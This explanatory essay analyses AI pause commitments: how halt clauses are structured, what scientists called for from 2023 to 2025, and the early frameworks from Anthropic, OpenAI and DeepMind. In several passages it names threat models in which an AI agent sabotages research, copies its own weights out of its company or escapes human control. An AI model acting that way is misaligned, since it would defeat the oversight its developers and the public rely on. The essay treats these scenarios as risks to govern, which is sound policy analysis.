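# Pausing AI development: what scientists asked for and what developers promised

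## What a promise to pause contains

A pause in AI development is a halt in the training, internal use or release of AI models. The term mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, scientists have called for work on such models to stop when safety measures are inadequate. The companies responded by publishing safety frameworks, policies in which they state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most contain a halt clause, which specifies when training, internal use or release must stop.

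Whether a halt clause would stop anything in practice depends on a few words in it that refer to particular stages in making a model.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, whose abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. In post-training, developers refine the base model by repeatedly rewarding the outputs they want, penalising those they do not, and testing the result. In integration, they connect the model to other software, such as a chat window,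 a web browser or a filter that blocks harmful requests. Deployment can be internal, for the company's own staff, or external, for customers or the public. Developers continue to monitor and update the system after deployment.

"Release" here means any step that gives people outside the company access to a model, whether they download its weights or use it through the company's servers. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the page that set out the idea behind most halt clauses, defines "scaling" as raising capabilities beyond anything seen before. This includes gains from better tools, prompting and fine-tuning, so a company that has stopped pre-training can still be scaling.

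METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives three reasons why powerful models, unlike most products, can be dangerous before customers get them, so that a test before release is not enough. Outsiders may steal the weights. Employees may misuse a model that only they can reach. An AI agent, a system that acts with little human direction, may pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. Training is also harder to undo than use. A company can end the risk from public or internal use by shutting off access, but once the weights exist, a thief can take them even if the company never trains the model further.

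A developer may have reason to stop before it trains a more capable model, before it lets staff rely on one, or before it releases one, and the reasons differ. *Beware delaying public deployment*, published by the newsletter AI Futures Notes in 2026, argues against relying on a stop before release, because an intervention at that point will probably come too late if a misaligned AI has already taken over the company's own AI research. It illustrates this with a fictional scenario, which is weak evidence that events will go that way. But the point about order doesn't depend on the scenario, since companies normally use a model internally before they release it.

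### Five elements of a halt clause

A halt clause is one kind of if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has a stated capability, the developer must have stated safeguards in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Safeguards are measures that keep a dangerous capability from causing harm, such as misuse filters, security for model weights and monitoring. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies to make such commitments while governments prepared to impose halts of their own.

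A promise to pause has five elements: the trigger, the activity that stops, the test for resuming, the person or body that decides, and the exceptions. Drafters often leave one or more implicit.

The trigger normally requires both that a model crosses a capability threshold (the level of dangerous ability at which the framework demands stronger safeguards) and that the safeguards are not good enough. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's example, a model crosses the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it could coach a malicious person to a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of building and releasing one. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Nobody can test this directly, because that would involve making the weapon. Testers set easier tasks instead, and a model that does well on them may still be unable to give that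 much help. A cautious drafter therefore sets the trigger early, when tests suggest that the threshold is near. A clause that applies once a developer "cannot rule out" a capability will stop work sooner than one that applies only after the developer has confirmed it.

Many thresholds are vaguer than the Carnegie example. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve earned 10% or less for setting numerical thresholds. Phrases like "meaningful uplift" did not specify how much uplift would count.

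What a developer stops doing should depend on which safeguard is missing. In an example about biological weapons on METR's 2023 page, a developer that cannot prevent misuse of a model keeps it from all users, including its own staff. A developer that cannot secure the weights refrains from building further models with the same capability until its security improves. A clause that covers only release does not prevent theft of the weights. In December 2025, before the changes of 2026, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight; six had both. The count is generous, since one framework qualified by mentioning mechanisms to pause development "when necessary".

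How long a pause lasts depends on the test for resuming. Stelling and colleagues want frameworks to pair each measure of danger with a measure of safeguard strength, and to keep work on hold until the safeguard reaches a set threshold. Their example of a usable threshold is a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. No framework scored above 10% for setting thresholds of this kind for deployment. Without a threshold, a pause ends when somebody judges the safeguards to be good enough. A pause with a fixed end date can end even if the safeguards haven't improved.

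Somebody has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards now pass. That could be the chief executive, a board, an outside auditor or a regulator. Stelling and colleagues report that the frameworks often don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. This matters more when the other elements are vague, because whoever decides then also decides what "meaningful" and "sufficient" mean.

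Exceptions allow a developer to continue even though a model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards have failed. In 2023 METR listed five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. These roughly cover the trigger, the activity, the test and the decision-maker, but not exceptions. METR dealt with those separately, when discussing the worry that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested a narrow exception for a developer that believes other companies' scaling poses an unacceptable risk and has exhausted other means of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe.

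The Carnegie Endowment primer offers a looser "escape clause" that lets a developer stop adhering if someone who does not adhere is close to building more capable models. METR's exception depends on how dangerous the rival is, but a company about to lose its lead to a rival with no framework could use the Carnegie exception even if the rival's models posed little danger.

### Two senses of "conditional"

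Under every if-then commitment, nothing stops until someone finds danger. METR thought this was a strength because people who want a moratorium and people who think it is too early to worry could both accept the same rule. But some people disagree about when danger begins and want an immediate stop whatever the tests show. METR edited its page in October 2023 after readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could reliably achieve an immediate one.

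The dispute over company promises concerns further conditions that apply after a developer has found the danger. A developer may promise to stop only if its rivals are behind or also acting safely, only if the expected benefits do not outweigh the risk, or only if its management still thinks stopping is wise. An unconditional pause commitment here means a promise to stop whenever safeguards are inadequate, regardless of rivals' conduct, cost or expected benefit. It removes only these further conditions, so a developer bound by it would never have to pause if its models stayed below the thresholds or its safeguards remained adequate.

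A promise to pause can depend on rivals' conduct in two ways. A competitor clause lets a developer lower its own requirements because a rival lacks comparable safeguards. A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise to delay that applies only if rivals are behind or are also acting safely. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 post for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund distinguish the two by where the developer starts. With a competitor clause, it starts with strict requirements and may relax them, while with a competitor-contingent commitment, it starts with lighter ones and adds to them when rivals do or when it has a clear lead. Both can lead to the same decision in the same circumstances, but the first developer has to justify weakening its safeguards, while the second can comply by doing nothing. Williams and Freund also note that a competitor clause makes the commitments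 it covers conditional in principle, even if the developer never invokes it.

Arguments for such provisions usually rely on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk a developer's models pose, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk those models add to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose there are no other sources of danger, and let R(D) be the yearly chance of a catastrophe if only the developer's models existed, R(V) the chance if only the rivals' did, and R(D,V) the chance with both. Then the absolute risk is R(D) and the marginal risk is R(D,V) − R(V).

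Suppose R(D) and R(V) are both 4%. If a terrorist could do the same harm with either model, having both available might raise the chance only to 4.5%, which makes the developer's marginal risk 0.5 percentage points. If the two dangers are independent, as they might be when the fear is that each company loses control of its own system, the combined chance is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, and the marginal risk is 3.84 points. The gap between the measures depends on how far one model can substitute for the other. Stelling and colleagues warn that judging risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry, since each company can cite the others to justify its own risk.

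### One model under three clauses

In an invented case, a developer has finished post-training a model, and tests show that it can guide a person with a science degree through making a dangerous pathogen, which puts it over the capability threshold. The framework allows a red team, a group whose job is to break the safeguards, at most 2 successful jailbreaks in 200 attempts, but the team achieves 12. Engineers expect to need four months to repair the filters. Security for the weights has passed its own test, so only release is at issue. Six weeks later, a rival releases a model of similar ability with hardly any filters.

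If the clause has no exceptions, the developer holds the model back until the red team gets through no more than twice, even if customers leave for the rival's release. Anyone who sees the test results can check compliance by comparing two numbers. But because stopping is so expensive, the company has a motive not to find that its model has crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund record this incentive among one developer's reasons for rewriting its framework in 2026. A clause without exceptions therefore needs a trigger that is hard for the company to deny.

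Now suppose the framework allows release if management judges the remaining risk acceptable. The chief executive notes that each successful jailbreak took skilled testers a full day, that staff watch accounts for suspicious use, and that hospitals want the model for drug research. She releases it in the first week without breaking any promise. She may be right to do so, because a limit of 2 in 200 might turn out to be a poor guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment primer warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two. But an outsider can't tell whether her judgement is sound or merely convenient, because either would satisfy the clause. If she holds the model back instead, she does so by choice, because the framework doesn't require a pause.

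With a competitor clause, the developer behaves for six weeks as it would under a promise with no exceptions. Then the rival's model appears, the requirement relaxes, and the developer can release its model about eleven weeks before its engineers expect to finish. The model is as easy to jailbreak as before. On the figures above, its absolute risk is still 4%, but its marginal risk has fallen from 4 percentage points to half a point because the two models are near substitutes. Adopting METR's 2023 conditions would make this route harder, because the company would first have to declare its own scaling unsafe.

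The competitor clause also makes the promise depend on management's judgement again. Someone at a company with a finished model waiting for release must decide whether the rival's model is comparable and its safeguards weaker, usually without access to the rival's internal tests. Williams and Freund see a perverse incentive to argue that the added risk is small even when it is not.

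## What scientists asked for, 2023 to 2025

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its first safety framework. Over the next two and a half years, scientists wrote or signed several more statements about the risks of frontier AI. The scientists broadly agreed that developers were racing towards systems nobody could reliably control, but differed on who should stop. The paper with the most eminent authors includes no explicit call for companies to pause.

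### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its staff drafted the letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign.

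The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures, but that number is only a rough guide to what scientists thought. Members of the public could sign, someone maliciously added false names in the first days, and some genuine signatories did not agree with everything in the letter.

Of the five elements of a promise to pause, the letter is most definite about the activity to be stopped, which is training alone. Labs could keep selling and studying the models they had, and could release any they had already trained. The signatories wanted labs to spend the pause making existing models safer, more accurate and easier to understand.

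The date would have triggered the pause whether or not anyone had found a dangerous capability, so the letter did not ask for an if-then commitment. Applying the pause required a way to tell which training runs counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", and critics complained that nobody knew what the phrase meant. The institute replied that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could cover runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number. A compute threshold would also have missed improvements from better tools and prompting, which METR counts as part of scaling.

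The letter is less clear about how the pause should end. Labs and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and systems that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the signatories did not say what should happen if the protocols weren't ready in time. They asked for a pause of "at least" six months, which allows a longer pause but doesn't require one. The institute expected the accompanying work on governance to take longer than six months, and hoped that the pause would build political will for it. The letter also contains a stricter principle with no time limit, that developers should build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable.

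The signatories wanted the labs to arrange a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors". If the labs could not do so quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The institute believed that the labs would welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve it. The letter therefore makes no exception for a lab whose rivals carry on, but it does not clearly ask one lab to stop alone either. A company could have answered that it would stop when the others did, and the signatories' remedy for that was the government moratorium.

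OpenAI had already written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of computation used for new models, but it had not said when. The signatories replied that the point had come, so their disagreement with OpenAI was about timing.

### The *Science* paper and its earlier versions

A second statement, in May 2023, asked for much less. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, collected more than 500 signatures for a declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME listed the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The one-sentence declaration did not specify any measure or who should take it, so they could sign without changing anything their companies did.

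On 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI safety summit, 24 researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short paper with concrete demands. The paper argued that if developers built advanced autonomous AI that day, nobody would know how to make it safe, and that governments lacked the institutions to prevent its misuse. Three of the researchers, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *Science* published the final version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

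The paper makes separate requests to governments and companies, and only the request to governments mentions stopping. That request concerns "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as ones that could escape human control. In the October 2023 text, governments had to be prepared to "pause development in response to worrying capabilities". In a revised preprint with the same title, Bengio and colleagues changed this to "halt their development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities", and the *Science* paper kept that phrase.

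The addition of deployment matters more than the change from "pause" to "halt". The first wording let a government stop a developer's work on a new model but did not expressly let it withdraw a finished one. However, the authors already wanted governments to be able to mandate access controls, which might achieve some of the same effect. "Halt" may sound more final, but in both versions the stop lasts until adequate protections are ready.

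Measured against the five elements, the paper's proposal is a nearly complete halt clause for governments. It covers development and deployment, includes a trigger and a test for resuming, and leaves the decisions to governments. The trigger and the test are vague because the paper does not define "worrying" or "adequate". The paper asked governments to be ready to halt development, not to halt it in 2023 or 2024.

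The revised preprint also put the burden on companies to show that their plans keep risks below an acceptable level. In the *Science* paper, this became a call for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Developers of other safety-critical technologies, such as aircraft, already have to produce them. *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* paper, lists safety cases among the recommendations, along with policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. These policies would impose strict requirements without a new political decision if progress is fast, and relax them if it slows.

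Governments were far from having this capacity. According to the Oxford release, the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, while the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, had $6.7 billion. The revised preprint had added the sentence "Governments should build these capacities now."

The request to companies barely changed between the two preprints. Both called on major AI companies to promptly set out if-then commitments, with specific safety measures for "specific red-line capabilities". The commitments had to be detailed and independently scrutinised. They were meant as a stopgap until regulations were "in place" or, in the revised preprint, "complete".

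A halt could be one of those safety measures, as it is in the Carnegie Endowment's version. But the request to companies did not explicitly mention a halt, and it did not include an unconditional commitment to pause. A company could have met the literal request by promising only to add filters and tighten security when it found a dangerous capability, provided that the promise was specific and outsiders could examine it.

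In a comment below an online copy of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, one co-author also distinguished it from calls for a pause, describing it as the first joint expert statement on what governments and technology companies should do "aside from pausing AI". That narrower aim probably widened its support. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor and president of the robotics company Covariant, had not signed either of the earlier statements, and told TIME that the cautiously optimistic tone of this one suited him better.

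In the Oxford release, Russell says the paper calls for strict regulation by governments, not "voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now* reported that the authors also released a policy supplement with the October 2023 text. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) introduces the supplement with a summary that urges governments and leading labs to ensure responsible development and does not mention a pause.

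### What surveyed experts thought

TIME observed that the October paper's recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 survey of experts. That month Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues published *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, which Bengio and colleagues cite. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can compete with people at almost any mental task. The researchers sent 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society 50 statements about what labs should do, and 51 of the experts replied. On average, respondents agreed with every statement, including one that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

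This survey is better evidence of expert opinion than a count of signatures, because the researchers put the same question to everyone and recorded disagreement. But the sample is small, and the researchers chose whom to ask. The statement about pausing also leaves open most of what later became contentious. Respondents could agree with it while holding very different views of what is "sufficiently dangerous". It doesn't mention rivals either, so someone who wanted a lab to stop whatever its rivals did could give the same answer as someone who would let the lab continue if its rivals did.

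### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

Scientists from China and the West discussed shutting down AI systems at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in October 2023. Participants included Bengio, Russell and Yao. The statement from the first meeting, IDAIS (2023), called AI safety a global public good and was addressed mainly to governments. The participants proposed "red lines" limiting what an AI system may do, and wanted any system that crossed one to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. They also wanted developers of the most advanced models to convince regulators, both during training and before deployment, that their systems would not cross these lines.

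The second demand is stricter for a developer. Unlike an if-then commitment, it would require the developer to show that danger was absent, and a regulator, rather than the company, would judge the evidence. Tests can reveal a capability more easily than they can rule one out, so a regulator who demanded strong proof might stop many harmless models.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. It did not settle where the lines should go. An agreement could forbid a use of AI, such as control of nuclear weapons, or a behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission. Whether it would require a developer to stop training would depend on how governments wrote it.

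A second campaign in 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence, went further than the pause letter. The statement, also an initiative of the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would remain until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build such a system safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the 2023 letter.

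This statement fixes one weakness of the 2023 letter by giving the ban no end date. The ban lifts only when there is both consensus and public support, and companies control neither. But the signatories did not say who would measure these conditions, and the ban applies to something that did not yet exist. A developer could keep training stronger models for years while maintaining that none of them was superintelligent. The 2023 letter avoided this problem by setting its limit at a model already on the market.

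| Text | Who must stop | What must stop | Trigger | Until when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | All AI labs | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None: stop at once | At least six months | The labs, then governments |
| Bengio and colleagues, request to governments | Developers of exceptionally capable systems | Development and deployment | "Worrying capabilities" | Adequate protections are ready | Governments |
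| Bengio and colleagues, request to companies | Nobody, in so many words | Nothing specified | Red-line capabilities, for safety measures | Not stated | Companies, under independent scrutiny |
| IDAIS, first statement | Whoever runs a system that crosses a red line | The system and all its copies | Crossing a red line | Not stated | Governments |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement | Everyone | Development of superintelligence | None: the ban applies at once | Scientific consensus and public support | No body named |

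### No exception for rivals

None of these texts allows a developer to continue development because a rival is doing so. The explicit exceptions for this from the period came from METR and the Carnegie Endowment, in their advice on drafting company policies.

The texts don't show that the scientists wanted each company to stop regardless of what the others did. A moratorium or an international ban binds every developer it covers, so it has less need of an exception for rivals than a company's promise, which binds only that company. Someone could consistently want governments to stop all the labs and still doubt that one careful lab should stop alone. The pause letter's general principle about confidence comes closest to a demand on each developer separately, but even there the signatories go on to ask for a collective pause.

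The preprints of the *Science* paper warned that companies might have to deploy AI widely and cut back on expensive human checks, or risk losing out to competitors. They concluded that governments needed the power to enforce standards and make international agreements. They did not suggest that a company under such pressure should lower its own standards.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the research institute GovAI, shows that tying a developer's promise to its rivals can make the promise stricter. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause if they found any, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree together to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they share one auditor and agree to pause if any of their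 models fails a set of tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

Under the third version, a developer might have to stop because a rival's model had failed. Under a competitor clause, by contrast, a rival's dangerous model becomes a reason for a developer to relax its own requirements. The GovAI proposal is more likely to reduce total risk if every important developer takes part. If one stays out, it continues while the others stop, which is the problem competitor clauses are meant to address.

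### Objections to a pause, and the replies

The most persistent objection to the pause was that other countries, especially China, would catch up. The Future of Life Institute answered that the pause would apply only to the largest training runs at a handful of developers, and that six months was too short for anyone to close the gap. It added that nobody "wins" by being first to build a system that may be uncontrollable.

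The point about six months is reasonable for a six-month pause but does not support a longer one, and the institute had itself said that the necessary work would take longer. The point also does not apply to the superintelligence statement, which has no end date. The claim that nobody wins does not depend on the length of a pause, but only people who already think loss of control is likely will find it persuasive. A government that expects its rival's next model to be controllable and useful in war will think it has something to lose by pausing.

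Supporters of a slowdown also argued that China might cooperate. The October 2023 paper had several authors at Chinese universities, and TIME judged that China was then furthest ahead in regulating AI, with rules for chatbots in force since that August. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Yao and other scientists from the international dialogues signed a letter welcoming a meeting between American and Chinese officials in Geneva that May. This is some evidence against the assumption that China would never accept limits, but weak evidence that it would agree to a pause, because rules for chatbots do not slow the training of stronger models and scientists cannot commit their governments.

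Other critics doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. The signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for one that outsiders could verify, and wanted authorities to track large pools of computing power. Such tracking has a practical basis, because the chips that train a frontier model sit in one or a few places. But no authority had a tracking system in 2023, so the proposed pause would have relied largely on the labs' word. The scientists who signed the September 2024 letter implicitly admitted that existing methods were not good enough. They proposed that governments, philanthropists and companies finance global AI safety and verification funds, which would pay for independent research into better technical checks.

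Some advocates thought voluntary promises were too weak and called for a stronger institution. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) argued that company commitments were an "inappropriate and insufficient response" to the risk of extinction. It proposed a multinational consortium to put advanced AI under democratic oversight, and a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any single system. A cap would settle in advance what the pause letter had left vague, and no company would need to judge its own model. But it would also block safe large models and allow dangerous small ones, and nearly every country with enough chips would have to comply.

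Some developers and commentators objected to the demand that governments license the development of the most capable models. They said licences would favour big companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was "completely false", because only companies building the largest and most capable models would need a licence. Russell pointed out that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of cafes and restaurants still open every year. Bengio's reply is stronger. A hygiene inspection costs far less than demonstrating that a frontier model is safe, so the number of new cafes is weak evidence of how licensing would affect AI companies. But even on Bengio's account, a young company would face the full cost just as it caught up with the leaders.

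Critics also pointed to the benefits that a pause would delay. The signatories of the 2023 letter answered that society could enjoy a long "AI summer" with the systems it already had. The institute cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them and banned certain kinds. Great progress in biotechnology followed. The precedent shows that researchers can pause without ending a field. However, those researchers mostly worked in universities and had no product to sell, while the institute itself thought the AI labs were under commercial pressure to continue.

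The appeal to existing systems answers only part of the complaint, because some benefits may depend on models more capable than GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues accepted that advanced AI could help cure diseases and raise living standards. They still argued for being ready to stop, reasoning that humanity can collect those benefits later but may not be able to undo a loss of control. How much delay that justifies depends on how likely a loss of control is and how much a pause would reduce the chance. Bengio and colleagues estimated neither, and people who accept their reasoning can reach opposite conclusions about a pause if their own guesses differ.

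## The first company promises to halt, 2023 and 2024

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published the first company policy with a promise to halt. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Four days after DeepMind, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul that in extreme cases they would not develop a model at all. These early promises apply almost regardless of what rivals do, but they are weaker on how a company would find out that it had to stop and who would decide.

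### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic (2023) based the structure of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matches a degree of dangerous capability with a set of precautions. ASL-1 is for models that obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. By a catastrophe, Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much help in building, say, a biological weapon. An ASL-3 model would either make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised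 to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic divided the precautions into containment and deployment measures. Containment measures, which are mostly about security, address the risk that a model could be stolen or escape even if nobody uses it, and they determine when Anthropic may train. Deployment measures, such as misuse filters and expert red-teaming, address the risks of people using the model, including Anthropic's own staff. The halt clause commits the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeds its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. The rest of the policy specifies which applies, since Anthropic must stop training if security is missing and delay deployment if the filters are missing. Without those rules, "and/or" would let the company choose whichever was easier. *Responsible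 Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic submitted to the British government, calls this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

Anthropic defined the trigger for self-copying unusually precisely. It listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to add a feature to a software library, and another was to plant a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, with a budget of about $1,000 per attempt, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders, but anyone with the transcripts could have checked the result. It had no numerical threshold for biological weapons and was still working out with experts which threats to test for.

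Anthropic also said it would test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computation that a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. It would do this even in the middle of training, and would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic meant the tests to give early warning, with a sixfold buffer between the model that triggered them and a dangerous one.

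If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, a test with a sixfold buffer is triggered at 100. A model tested at 99 units can grow fourfold, to 396, before the next test, which is still a third short of the danger level. The calculation depends on Anthropic being able to tell how far its tests are from real danger.

If a model triggered a test before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, but it had to amend the policy with the board's approval before resuming training. If the model was close to the next level, training stayed paused until the containment measures were in place. If the model had already reached that level, staff would lock down the weights immediately, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

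Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. Being able to afford a pause would weaken the company's motive to avoid finding a danger.

The policy makes one exception, for "a situation of extreme emergency", in which Anthropic "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, where AI would help with the defence. A rival company with a better product and poor filters would fall far short of this description, but the rogue state is only an example, so the exception has no fixed boundary. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, which does not require their permission, and would make its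 case in public as far as possible.

According to a footnote in RSP 1.0, Anthropic judged a model's danger against a baseline of resources such as search engines and textbooks, but left out other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom". A catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was therefore unacceptable even if other companies' models already posed one. This is much closer to a limit on absolute risk than to a limit on marginal risk. Apart from the emergency exception, the commitment to pause was unconditional, although the board could change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

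### OpenAI's two cut-offs

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that Aleksander Madry, the company's head of preparedness, told reporters the field needed science. The framework tracks four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without people. OpenAI would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, with and without safeguards.

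The halt clause is based on a model's score after OpenAI has added safeguards. OpenAI may deploy a model only if it scores medium or below in every category, and may develop it further only if it scores high or below in every category. If a model still scores high for cyberattacks, for example, the company cannot release it but can keep training it. If it still scores critical, further development has to stop as well.

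OpenAI (2023) defined a high score for weapons as, among other things, enabling someone who had taken an introductory biology course to create a biological threat. A model would score critical if it enabled anyone to create a known threat, or an expert to create a new one comparable to the most dangerous class of biological agents. It would score critical for autonomy if it could do AI research entirely by itself, or copy itself out of the company despite the security in place at the time.

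OpenAI said it would act on forecasts as well as test results. In one of its worked examples, staff discover a better prompting technique and calculate that the next model's cybersecurity risk will reach "critical" within six months. Training and development of that model then stop until safeguards lower the rating to "high". OpenAI also planned to test more often than Anthropic, each time effective compute had more than doubled.

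OpenAI's cut-offs are less strict than they first appear. The company counted restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible safeguard, so it might still give selected customers a model too dangerous for the public. It could also continue work that made a critical model safer, and nobody outside the company would decide which work qualified. Security is a larger gap, because OpenAI promised to protect a model from theft by the time it scored high without safeguards but, unlike Anthropic, did not say it would stop training if the protection was late.

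The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but he appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse his decision. The framework also provides for independent auditors to check the scores. OpenAI told the advisory group to prefer the least disruptive measures and described a pause as the "last resort (but potentially necessary)". The group will therefore look for another safeguard before recommending a pause. This is reasonable if the safeguard works, but it lets the company avoid stopping when nobody can tell whether it does.

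In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework as better than he had expected, but thought its critical thresholds were too high and that it relied on people at OpenAI honouring its spirit instead of gaming the metrics. The complaint about thresholds matters more for a promise to pause, because the framework never requires development to stop below the critical level.

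The beta framework has no exception for rivals. In an update published before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said both cut-offs were still in force.

### Google DeepMind, and sixteen signatures in Seoul

Google DeepMind announced its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, in a post by Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose severe risks in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model reaches the first autonomy level, for example, if it can acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware.

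DeepMind planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with a buffer of at least sixfold, according to the post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. This leaves less margin than Anthropic's scheme. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the test would flag it at 100, a model that passes at 99 units can grow to 594 before the next test. If the buffer was even slightly overestimated, the model could already be dangerous by then.

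DeepMind's promise to stop was also weaker than Anthropic's. If a model triggered the early-warning tests before the safeguards were ready, DeepMind would put further deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise tests. Anthropic could also write a new test, but only after pausing. DeepMind described its measures as a "spectrum of mitigation options", which suggests a list to choose from more than a set of requirements.

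On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. The UK government had added more names by February 2025.

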